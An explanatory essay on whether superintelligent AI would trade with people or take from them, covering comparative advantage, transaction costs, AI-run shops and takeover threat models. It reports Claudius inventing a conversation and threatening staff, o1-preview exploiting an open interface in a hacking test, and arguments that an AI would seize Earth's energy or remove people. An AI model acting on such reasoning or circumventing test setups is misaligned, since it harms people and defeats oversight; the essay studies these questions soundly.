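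A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so $5 buys less than nine minutes of sweeping. Grace thinks sweeping floors is among the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage. Ants could also clear buildup from pipes, clean the outsides of skyscrapers, look for leaks inside walls, or dig a tunnel for a pipe without anyone digging up the garden. Farmers have used ants to control pests since about 400 AD. People could get almost none of this work by force, since killing a colony yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

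By these estimates, people and ants could both gain from trade, and the ants would earn plenty of food. But an ant can't understand the offer, and may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Grace points out that even a very simple deal would help. If a colony would leave a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, the owner would save the effort of killing it. Some readers objected that an owner who could talk to ants would threaten them and keep the honey. This objection is about whether the stronger party does better by taking than by trading, and it applies however well the two sides can communicate.

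AI systems can talk to people, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants won't exist between AI and humans, but she doesn't claim that this makes people safe. Ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. At that point, she writes, people will be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants could communicate. But AI might become very powerful well before then, and people could still be useful in a range of niches for a while.

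### What ants lack

The main reply to Grace is that the problem goes beyond communication. Ants are physically able to clean a pipe, but they could not understand a request to clean one pipe and leave another alone, or work out what to do if the pipe were blocked. People do get useful work from insects when it matches what the insects do anyway, as with honeybees. For most other jobs, a shared language would be little help with a creature that can't adapt how it does a task.

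A superintelligence may find people lacking in the same way. It could describe a job to them in plain English, but it might have to break the job into such small steps, with so many warnings, that doing the work without them would be easier. People are far more flexible than ants, but they may still not be flexible enough for the jobs that remain.

Grace answers that trade requires only a few shared concepts, not everything the smarter party can think. One reader suggested that an ant colony with the understanding of a dog could do many of the jobs on her list, because it would only need to give a learned response to a signal. Even monkeys in Bali barter, stealing tourists' belongings and exchanging them for snacks. These are good reasons to think that some trade would be possible, but they don't show that it would be worth the trouble. The jobs that need the least understanding are probably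 also the easiest to automate.

Experience with animals suggests that communication is not enough to make trade happen. People can communicate with dogs, but they own, train and breed them and rarely bargain with them. Chimpanzees understand far more than ants do, yet one reader doubted that any service a chimpanzee could sell would be worth $20,000 a year, let alone the risk that it might attack someone.

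Another reader gave four conditions for trade with ants:

- People could communicate with them cheaply.
- The ants kept their bargains.
- They did some useful kind of work reliably.
- People could not build something that did the same work with fewer resources.

The reader expected the last condition to fail between a superintelligence and humans. Newman and Lermen raised this same objection about copying, which is strong only if the AI can keep adding machines.

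### The condition for trade

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) recalls the economist Ronald Coase's argument from 1937 that firms exist partly because buying things in a market is itself costly. For an economy of AI agents, its list of such costs includes delays, gaps in audits and the burden of human overrides. For an AI that might hire a person, the main costs fit into one condition:

S > P + E + W + C + I

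S is the AI time that an hour of human work saves, and P is the price paid for that hour. E, W, C and I are the costs of explaining the work, waiting for it, checking it and insuring against mistakes. All six must be in the same unit, such as seconds of AI time.

In the cafeteria example, these costs can easily cancel the gain. Suppose sweeping the floor takes a person 20 minutes and costs $11.67. Ants who understood English would save the owner $6.67 before the cost of supervision, but a $35-an-hour supervisor would use up that saving in about 11 minutes a day.

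If the person in the reports and repairs example accepts the lowest price that makes the trade worthwhile for them, the slower AI can spend up to 108 seconds on everything else the trade involves for each hour of repairs without losing from the trade. The faster AI can spend only 0.54 seconds.

In both cases, that is the time the AI needs to write three reports. The AI's own work, such as writing instructions, may therefore be no obstacle, because it takes less time as the AI gets faster. The same is true of checking a repair, if the AI can do it from photographs or measurements. Steps that depend on how fast people work, or on what happens in the physical world, are the problem.

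Waiting is one of these. The person needs half an hour for a repair that takes the faster AI 0.36 seconds. The AI can do other things, but the broken machine stands idle. If the running machine's output is worth more than three reports an hour, the lost half hour cancels the gain from hiring the person. Three reports an hour is 3 percent of what the slower AI can write and 0.015 percent of what the faster one can. An AI would probably not have a person repair anything its own work depended on.

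A faster AI also loses more work when there is an accident. Suppose a bad repair sometimes stops the AI for half an hour. The slower AI loses 50 reports and the faster one loses 10,000, so the faster AI needs a much more reliable worker.

| | Slower AI | AI 200 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI time that an hour of repairs saves | 144 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| Lowest price the person would accept | 36 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
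| Most that all the other costs can add up to | 108 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
| Half-hour stoppages it can tolerate, if it has no other costs | one in 33 repairs | one in 6,667 repairs |

The risk of sabotage could also keep people from trading with ants. A reader of Grace's essay supposed that 1 percent of talking ants would take an order to leave as an insult and devote themselves to sabotage. The reader would then refuse to deal with the colony at all, even if the other 99 percent kept their word.

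AI systems also make mistakes, so only the extra risk from using a person counts. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) includes this in a model of when a firm replaces an employee. The firm compares the total cost of the person and the AI, including risks such as unreliable work, breaches of rules and damage to its reputation, and chooses the cheaper one. People can therefore keep jobs in which AI errors are especially costly, but this protection weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Banerjee and Singh also assume, rather than find, that the cost of AI rises no faster with ability than the cost of human skill does.

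### How neighboring steps can take a person's job

The condition treats an hour of repairs as a separate job, but in most work each step uses the result of the last. Giving one step to someone else means stopping to hand over the work and then checking the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) proves that AI can end up doing a step at which a person has the comparative advantage, because of the steps before and after it.

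In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps using as little human time as possible. A worker can do a step by hand or ask an AI to do it. If checking one attempt takes time t, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, a step done with AI takes t/q of human time on average, because the worker repeats the request until the result is right. Demirer and colleagues use "comparative advantage" to mean that a step, considered alone, takes less human time by hand than with AI.

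The firm can also let AI do several steps in a row, which they call a chain. The worker then checks only the result of the last step. This saves checks, but an attempt fails if any step in the chain fails. Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | by hand, 25 |
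| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | by hand, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | with AI, 4.4 |

If each step goes to whichever of the worker or AI would take less of the worker's time on that step alone, the total is 35.4 units. If AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time, so the worker needs nearly four attempts on average. But each attempt takes only 4 units to check, so the total is 15.6. The worker therefore gives AI the second step, even though using AI for that step alone would take almost twice as much of the worker's time as doing it by hand.

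The general proof shows that however large the person's advantage at a step, some neighboring steps would make it cheapest to give that step to AI. In the example, making AI more reliable at any of the three steps can never return the middle one to the person. Demirer and colleagues note that the result is local because it holds the rest of the sequence fixed. It doesn't contradict Ricardo's theorem, which assumes that cloth and wine are separate goods and that swapping them costs nothing.

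The key assumption is that a long chain takes no more effort to check than its last step would alone. That seems reasonable for a computer program that either runs or doesn't, but less so for a report whose errors could have come from bad data three steps earlier. Demirer and colleagues say the same effect would occur if longer chains took somewhat more checking. Checking an attempt takes 4 units in the example, and the chain would still take less effort than dividing the work by comparative advantage if checking took anything under about 9. If the worker had to check all three steps every time, one attempt would take 32.5 units and the chain would no longer save effort.

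Some evidence suggests that firms already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined usage records from Anthropic's Claude with lists of the tasks in more than 850 American occupations. Similar tasks were more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI also did the neighboring tasks. One weakness is that a language model ordered the tasks, but the same pattern appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered. The records show how people use AI, not which uses would be cheapest, so they are consistent with the theory but do not prove it.

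A professor wipes the blackboard even though the university could pay someone much less to do it, because stopping the lecture, finding that person and explaining what needs doing would take more time than it saved. For the same reason, a sufficiently fast AI would do almost any small job itself rather than ask a person to do it.

Work is easier to hand over at some points than at others. Demirer and colleagues mention finished designs and signed-off specifications, which one worker can describe briefly to the next. People would therefore be more likely to keep whole stretches of work between such points than single steps in the middle of an AI's work. In this model, people also keep the job of checking the end of each chain, but only because the model excludes AI from that job.

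### Human coordinators beside stronger AI

Organizing work is also a job, and people might be better at it than AI. Imas, Koh and Legg, all of Google DeepMind, study this possibility in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), using a model of how people and AI systems form teams.

Each worker in the model has some skill at particular tasks, called competence, and at working with others, called coordination. Competence raises what a team produces at any size, while coordination determines how large the team can grow before extra members get in each other's way. One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are bad at both coding and writing but make larger teams work better. Anyone can earn 0.25 outside these teams, and running one copy of an AI costs 1.

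| | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI that matches the average person in competence and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI that beats everyone at coding and writing but not at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All 14 people keep their jobs when AI matches the average person. When AI becomes better than everyone at the tasks, the coordinators join teams of AIs, and the coders and writers move to a smaller market. The coordinators then earn more than the specialists, but 80 percent less than they did before AI. Their wage is almost twice what they could earn elsewhere, but the model does not include the cost of living, so we can't tell whether it is enough to buy food.

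People have no work left in a version of the model with one type of human when:

best task ratio + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + m) ≤ w / r

The best task ratio is the person's productivity divided by the AI's, at the task where that ratio is highest. Here m is the size that an all-AI team would choose, w is the person's income outside the teams, and r is the cost of running an AI copy. As AI gets better at the tasks, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second doesn't change because it depends only on coordination. If the second term is larger than w / r, people keep some work no matter how competent AI becomes.

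Another of the paper's examples comes close to that. In it, AI becomes 12 times as skilled as the coordinators at the task but stays much worse at coordination, at 0.2 against 0.9. The first term is then 0.083 and the second 0.925, which add up to 1.008. The outside income and the cost of an AI copy are both 1, so the coordinators are only just worth hiring. By the same formula, they would lose their work once AI was about 13.4 times as skilled. If they were willing to work for 0.9, they would keep it however skilled AI became.

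AI can replace people before it coordinates as well as they do. In a third example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, human coordination is 0.95, and people can earn 0.6 elsewhere. People have work when AI coordination is 0.8, but by the formula they lose it at about 0.88. In the example with 14 people, some coordinators are out of work once AI coordinates well enough for teams to grow without limit. When AI is superior at everything, both coordinators are out of work, though the coders and writers still have jobs. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI at the threshold of superintelligence, not AI that keeps improving.

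The model assumes that firms can make unlimited copies of AI at a fixed price, while the number of people is fixed. It also assumes that each worker has a single coordination score that doesn't depend on their teammates, so in the model someone who is good at organizing people is equally good at organizing AIs, even far more capable ones. The comparison with ants casts doubt on the assumption about coordination. If coordination gets harder as the gap in ability grows, people could lose the second term of the formula even while AIs are still bad at working with each other.

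AI agents do seem to coordinate poorly so far. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. They add that this probably understates the value of large groups, because large groups also finish sooner. They count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents, as another coordination failure because the agents were not doing their assigned task. But those agents organized themselves through a message board without a human coordinator, which suggests that AI may not need one for long.

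### Whether the costs can fall fast enough

A weaker AI could act as an interpreter between the strongest AI and people by turning the strongest AI's requests into instructions, answering people's questions and inspecting the results. *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?* (2026) argues that AI tools in medicine may shift transaction costs more than they reduce them, but that this can still be worthwhile if it saves the time of scarce clinicians. Similarly, using an interpreter could be worthwhile if it saves the strongest AI's scarce time.

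But an interpreter also uses compute. Suppose it spends ten seconds on each hour of human repairs. If it needs as much compute as the faster AI in the example, ten seconds is far more than the 0.54 seconds available, so it would have to run on less than about a nineteenth of that compute. At the slowest rate of decline that Epoch AI reported for the price of a given level of performance, ninefold a year, that reduction would take about 16 months. But if the strongest AI also got nine times as much work out of its compute each year, the gain from hiring a person would shrink just as quickly, and the interpreter would always use more compute than hiring a person saved. It might also need to become more capable to keep understanding the stronger system. And an interpreter that can judge a repair may well be able to make one, so people would have to compete with it too.

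*Standard tasks* take less work to explain and check because the AI can reuse the same instructions and tests. *The Headless Firm* (2026) hypothesizes that coordination costs grow more slowly than a system's complexity if AI agents share a standard interface and reusable tests. Connecting every pair of 1,000 parties separately would take 499,500 arrangements, but with a shared standard each party needs only one connection. The hypothesis fails if the parties' work becomes more interdependent as their number grows.

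The same method could work for people, but it would probably favor AI even more, because tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests are also good for training AI. The human jobs that last longest may be those that are hard to standardize, and these also take the most work to explain and check.

*Bulk contracts* spread a fixed amount of the AI's time over many hours of human work. If the AI needs ten seconds to explain a type of repair, and only has to explain it once, an order for 19 hours of work brings the time it spends below 0.54 seconds per hour of work. If the AI becomes another 200 times as fast but the explanation still takes ten seconds, the order has to cover about 3,700 hours, almost two years of one person's work. An AI could place an order that large with a company or a town, so bulk contracts can offset further gains in AI speed for a long time.

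Time spent on checks is harder to spread over many hours of work. Suppose the AI needs five seconds to inspect an hour's repairs, however fast it is, because it has to watch the machine run. It can then spare the time to inspect only about one hour in ten. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine for bad work has to exceed ten hours' pay. After another 200-fold improvement, the AI could inspect only about one hour in 1,900, and the fine would have to be almost a year's pay, which few workers could put up in advance.

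Groups of people could do the explaining and checking themselves. If ten repairers need one manager and the group earns one report per repair, 11 people share 20 reports an hour, so each gets about 1.8 instead of 2. The AI pays nothing extra. An hour of repairs is worth at most four reports to either AI, and a person working alone can write one report an hour. The group can therefore spend up to three hours organizing each hour of repairs before its members would be better off writing their own reports. This limit stays the same as AI gets faster, if it improves equally at both tasks.

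That makes human contractors more promising than interpreters, but the cost comes out of people's pay. Near the three-hour limit, people would earn barely more than they could without trade. Contracts would not speed up the repairs either, so people would be left with work that can wait half an hour and does little harm when it goes wrong.

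## What AI systems need people for in 2026

A few AI agents already run small businesses and hire people, so far mostly for physical work the agents cannot do themselves. In AI research, people still set priorities, step in when agents need help and judge the results. These cases do not yet test the Ricardian argument, which is about the work people keep doing after AI has become better at it.

### The office shop

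The first of these businesses sold goods from a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the business for about a month under the name Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. According to its instructions, people at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the refrigerator for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The published instructions leave the fee blank.

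This was only partly a market. Andon Labs supplied the labor and played the wholesaler, without making that clear to Claudius. Claudius could ask questions for free, which removed one of the transaction costs that can prevent a trade. It once invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then threatened to find other restockers. It had little chance of finding any, because its email tool could not send real emails.

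The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. These were pricing mistakes, so the losses are weak evidence about whether the restocking was worth paying for.

In phase two of *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), newer models with better tools ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. By Anthropic's own figures, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, approved purchases and resolved the agents' problems with customers.

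Claudius also tried to hire a security officer itself. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered that employee the job at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. A minimum wage can stop an AI from paying people very little, but it also prevents the trade if their work is worth less than the minimum to the AI.

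### The store and the café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with paid staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs leased a San Francisco shop for $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff.

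One employee took the job for $24 an hour without health benefits, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) adds that two women earned $2 an hour less than the one man, a difference Luna attributed to his longer retail experience. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay.

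The store has not made a profit. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found in September that Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that sales brought in far less than the model cost to run. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time workers at $24 an hour would earn about $42,000 in that time. The $40,000 spent and the low sales can hardly have covered both, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of these costs separately.

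The store also divides its work badly. Customers have to order from Luna over a telephone even when a clerk is standing at the counter. The SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that the store didn't sell lollipops. Buying from the clerk would have been quicker. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

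Supervision has been a problem too. Stan reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reassess the worker. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. When an AI employs people, somebody may therefore have to check the AI's management as well as the workers' work.

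Andon Labs' other business with staff is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that about 30 people answered Mona's job advertisement. Mona passed over those with doctorates and hired a man who had made coffee for four years. By June, the café had 18,486 kronor left of its original 300,000 (about $28,000). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put the café's sales in roughly its first month at just over $5,700.

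These businesses show that AI agents can recruit people and give them work, but they are poor evidence that the agents gain from it, because Andon Labs supplied the money for the wages. Profit was also not the main purpose. The store's lead employee told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales and were just seeing what went right or wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Barmann sees no clear purpose in the store beyond marketing for the startup (*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, 2026).

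Better evidence may come from Pion, a platform Andon Labs announced in September for people who want to hand a business over to AI agents. Owners with their own money at stake would have more reason to notice whether each employee is worth the wage.

### Human work in AI research

AI companies are a more demanding test of what AI systems still need people for than a shop with few customers. Their researchers are expensive, so the companies have a strong incentive to let agents do whatever agents can do well.

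OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone.

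Anthropic published a different measure the same month, in a post on the pace of AI development. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The figure is self-reported, like OpenAI's, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Kirgis and colleagues provide an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run of one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and the judges had their own answers to compare with the agents'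 work. But the results suggest that research still needed people's judgment even when agents could do the engineering.

### Checking what AI produces

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu give a reason to expect this pattern. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the second depends on how fast people can read, test and understand. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check the results in seconds. Longer tasks are harder to check, so they expect checking to become the bottleneck.

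Catalini and colleagues warn that having AI do the checking, the obvious way around this limit, can give false confidence because AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check. In a small example from phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Cash approved Claudius' requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. These were 2025 models, and a checker with different training might have caught the mistake.

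Catalini and colleagues don't expect human verification to be a secure job. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and AI is taking over those parts, so fewer people will become experts. Existing experts are turning what they know into training data for their replacements. Companies also have an incentive to skip checks when the errors will harm somebody else.

A shortage of new experts should raise the wages of those who remain for as long as companies want their work, but better training data and skipped checks would reduce that demand. The paper proposes making companies liable for the harm that unchecked AI does, which would give them a reason to keep paying for checks. Its argument is theoretical, and it doesn't measure how much companies now spend on verification or what verifiers earn.

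### Better, cheaper or required

An AI might use a person because the person is better at the task or cheaper, or because a law or the AI's owner requires it. Most of the cases above clearly fit one of these reasons.

| Work | Why a person does it |
|---|---|
| Restocking the office shop, making coffee in Stockholm | Better: the agents have no means of doing it |
| Getting the shop's agents out of bad deals | Better: the agents missed the problem |
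| Judging the agents' research results | Better, in the opinion of the papers' original authors |
| Approving Claudius' purchases | Required by the owners |
| Notarizing the lease on Luna's store | Required by law |
| Setting OpenAI's research priorities | Required by the owners, and perhaps better |
| Stepping in during OpenAI's agent tasks | Better or cheaper: the published figure doesn't distinguish them |

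The notary comes from PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which reports that Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself.

Mona can't make coffee, so the barista in Stockholm has an absolute advantage as well as a comparative one, and the absolute advantage is enough to explain why Mona hired him. People who cite Ricardo for reassurance are claiming that the barista would still have work if a machine made better coffee faster. Only tasks that AI could do at least as well as a person, but at a higher cost, can test this claim.

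Legal requirements are no better as evidence, because Luna's store would have needed a human notary even if AI could do the work better and for less. Jobs that the law reserves for humans could provide a lasting income, but that would depend on who makes the rules and whether they can enforce them.

OpenAI's interventions could include some work that people do because they are cheaper than AI agents. Suppose an agent gets stuck, and a researcher who earns $90 an hour can fix the problem in ten minutes for $15. If the agent could never fix it, the researcher is better at the task. In the Ricardian case, the agent could fix it in two minutes by running many copies of itself, but this would use $40 of compute. The researcher is slower but cheaper, because that compute is worth more in other uses. If the cost of the compute fell to $5, the researcher would have to accept $30 an hour to keep the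 work.

A laboratory could tell these cases apart by withholding help from a random sample of stuck agents and recording how many recovered, how long they took and how much compute they used. Many would presumably fail today. If nearly all of them later succeeded alone, and faster than a person could, but the laboratory still paid people to step in, the reason for using people would have shifted from absolute to comparative advantage. If the laboratory stopped paying people to step in as soon as agents could manage alone, AI would have replaced people without a stage in which they were used for their comparative advantage.

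Changes in the price of compute provide another test of the Ricardian argument. When compute becomes more expensive, companies should give people more of the work that is assigned on price, but the amount of work people do because AI can't do it, or because the law reserves it for people, should hardly change. For example, the 38 percent rise in H100 rents by March 2026 would raise the cost of a $12 fix to about $16.60, so the laboratory would save money by paying the researcher $15 instead. Records of companies moving tasks back from AI to people because compute became more expensive, with no loss of quality before the move, would be good evidence for the argument.

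Whether AI agents would hire people for physical work because of comparative advantage can't be tested until robots can do that work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, joked at a business conference that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software has no way to operate one. Anthropic had already experimented with using a robot dog instead of people, but for a task other than running a shop. Suppose a robot could do everything a $24-an-hour shop assistant does, and do it better. If the robot cost $30 an hour, an agent that kept the assistant would be trading on comparative advantage. If the robot cost $15 an hour, the assistant would have to take a pay cut of more than a third to keep the job, and the minimum wage might not allow that.

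## Earth's sunlight and the choice between trading and taking

Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco store, has to pay its clerks because it can neither force them to work nor take what they own. A superintelligence might be able to do both. It would then trade with people only if trading were worth more to it than taking from them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in September 2024 that trading with humans would be worth less to superintelligences than taking Earth's sunlight. He was replying to advocates of faster AI development who claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. His posts on Twitter became MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

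### A request for $77

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that falls on the planet. Earth's share of the Sun's output is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

Here r is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometers. By leaving the gap, the superintelligence would lose less than half a billionth of the solar energy it could collect. The full loss would be somewhat higher, because it would also have to keep the collectors' heat away from Earth.

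Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligent AI to leave Earth its sunlight with asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to give it.

Some readers found the comparison unfair because Arnault gives to charity and because people would be asking to keep something they already have. One reader suggested imagining instead that Arnault had taken over a company that earned $77 a year, and that its founder asked to keep receiving that sum as a pension. The real Arnault might well agree. Yudkowsky later explained that he was making a narrower point, that whether Arnault pays depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and hardly at all on how rich he is. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts, and he could spend it on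 far more than three billion things.

People might instead try to buy the sunlight. Yudkowsky likens this to raising the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. This would work only if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

### Better uses for the same land and light

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute Ricardo's theorem. In his own example, two countries need hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the labor this takes from 26 hours to 25 for Freedonia, the more productive country, and from 50 hours to 45 for Sylvania.

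The example leaves out what Freedonia could do with Sylvania's land. If Freedonia could settle its own workers there, and they supplied the same 50 hours of labor, it would gain 50 hours of work minus whatever it takes to support the settlers, while trade saves it only one hour. Yudkowsky objects that the theorem assumes everyone's labor "just ontologically goes on existing". It takes both groups of workers as given, so it does not cover the possibility that one could replace the other.

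He says the assumption failed for horses, since their owners could stop feeding them. His other example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could gain from trade with Native Americans, and often did in the fur trade. But where they wanted farmland, the land could be worth more to them than anything its inhabitants had to sell.

Sunlight is an extreme version of the same problem. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts. Solar panels capturing 20 percent of that could run about 350 trillion AI workers at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses. That is more than 40,000 AI workers for every living person. Even if each AI worker did only as much as one person, the average person's work would have to be worth more than 40,000 times as much as an AI worker's to justify leaving people all of Earth's sunlight.

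People need far less sunlight than that to survive. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would power every human body, which is about one part in 200,000 of the light that reaches Earth. If crops store 1 percent of the light they receive as food, feeding everyone takes about one part in 2,000. The light that grows one person's food could then run about 20 AI workers. Human labor might be worth that much light while AI is still clumsy at some tasks, but it could never plausibly be worth all the light that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted only people's labor would have reason to keep them fed, but little reason to preserve the oceans and forests they don't depend on.

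### Why an AI might want all of it

A superintelligence content with a few gigawatts would not need Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies won't stop at building such AIs. In his example, if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer and do new engineering, and training on hard problems rewards persistence.

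His example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1-preview model. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a control interface left open by mistake and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret the model was meant to steal. This is good evidence that models trained on hard problems look for ways around obstacles, but it does little to show that they will seek unlimited energy, because the task ended as soon as the model had the secret.

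Yudkowsky also argues that an AI content with "good enough" could still build a successor that is not, because that might be the easiest way to do its work. And if training gives an AI a jumble of goals, at least one of them will probably benefit a little from every extra bit of energy. These arguments are more persuasive because a single such goal, or a single such AI among many, could be enough. But they hold only if no person or other AI can stop that AI.

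### Trading, taking a share or taking everything

As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, a party that can use force does not have to trade. A powerful AI therefore has three options:

- *Trade* with people, which earns it the value of what they supply, less the price and the transaction costs.
- *Take a share* of what people produce, which earns it the value of that share, less the cost of keeping people alive and obedient.
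- *Remove people*, which earns it the value of the land, energy and matter they use, less the cost of the fight.

The LessWrong post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which an AI gains much more by taking a person's energy than by trading with them. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI trades two hamburgers for a video, it uses 10 joules instead of 20. But if it takes the 10,000 joules the person would have used to make that video, it can make 500 videos.

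In the post's example, the person makes a hundred videos a day and the universe lasts only one day. According to the post, the AI would then try to seize the energy even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand. But by the post's own figures, a hundred trades would save the AI 1,000 joules and it could seize a million, so an attempt that ends the trade is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than one in a thousand. If the AI became ten times as efficient at making both goods, each trade would save it only 1 joule, and the threshold would fall to one in ten thousand.

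The reports and repairs example can include all three options. Each hour, the person uses one unit of electricity to make two repairs, which save the AI enough time to write four reports. If the AI pays one report per repair, it gains two reports. If it instead takes both repairs, gives the person one report's worth of food, and puts half a report's worth of effort into guarding the person, it gains 2.5. Suppose also that removing the person would free that unit of electricity but use up half its value.

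| Reports the AI can write with one unit of electricity | Gain from trade | Gain from taking a share | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the AI does best by exploiting the person, though it would switch to trade if guarding them meant giving up more than one report an hour. In the other rows, it does best by removing them. Removal would stop being the best choice only if the fight used up more than 75 percent of the electricity's value in the second row, and nearly 99.9 percent in the third.

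The electricity is worth this much only if the AI can't easily get more elsewhere. An AI with access to space might use other energy sources for a long time before turning to people's share. But as long as it could use more energy, that share would still be worth something to it.

A common objection is that powerful countries mostly trade with weak neighbors instead of conquering them. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, these countries have reasons to trade that an AI might lack. No country is thousands of times as productive as another at everything. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would struggle to replace or control. Countries also suffer damage in war, rarely plan far ahead, and have to persuade their own citizens to fight. If AI could replace the people and rebuild the infrastructure cheaply, most of the value would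 lie in land and energy, which are easier to seize.

### How little it would cost to spare people

The figures so far are for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that such an AI would kill everyone if it held all the power, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks an AI could easily care a little about people, and that this might be enough for it to keep them alive.

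An AI that kept people alive would lose resources mostly through delay, because it would have to expand its industry more carefully. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually control. He thinks preserving Earth's environment would require more than sheltering people, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

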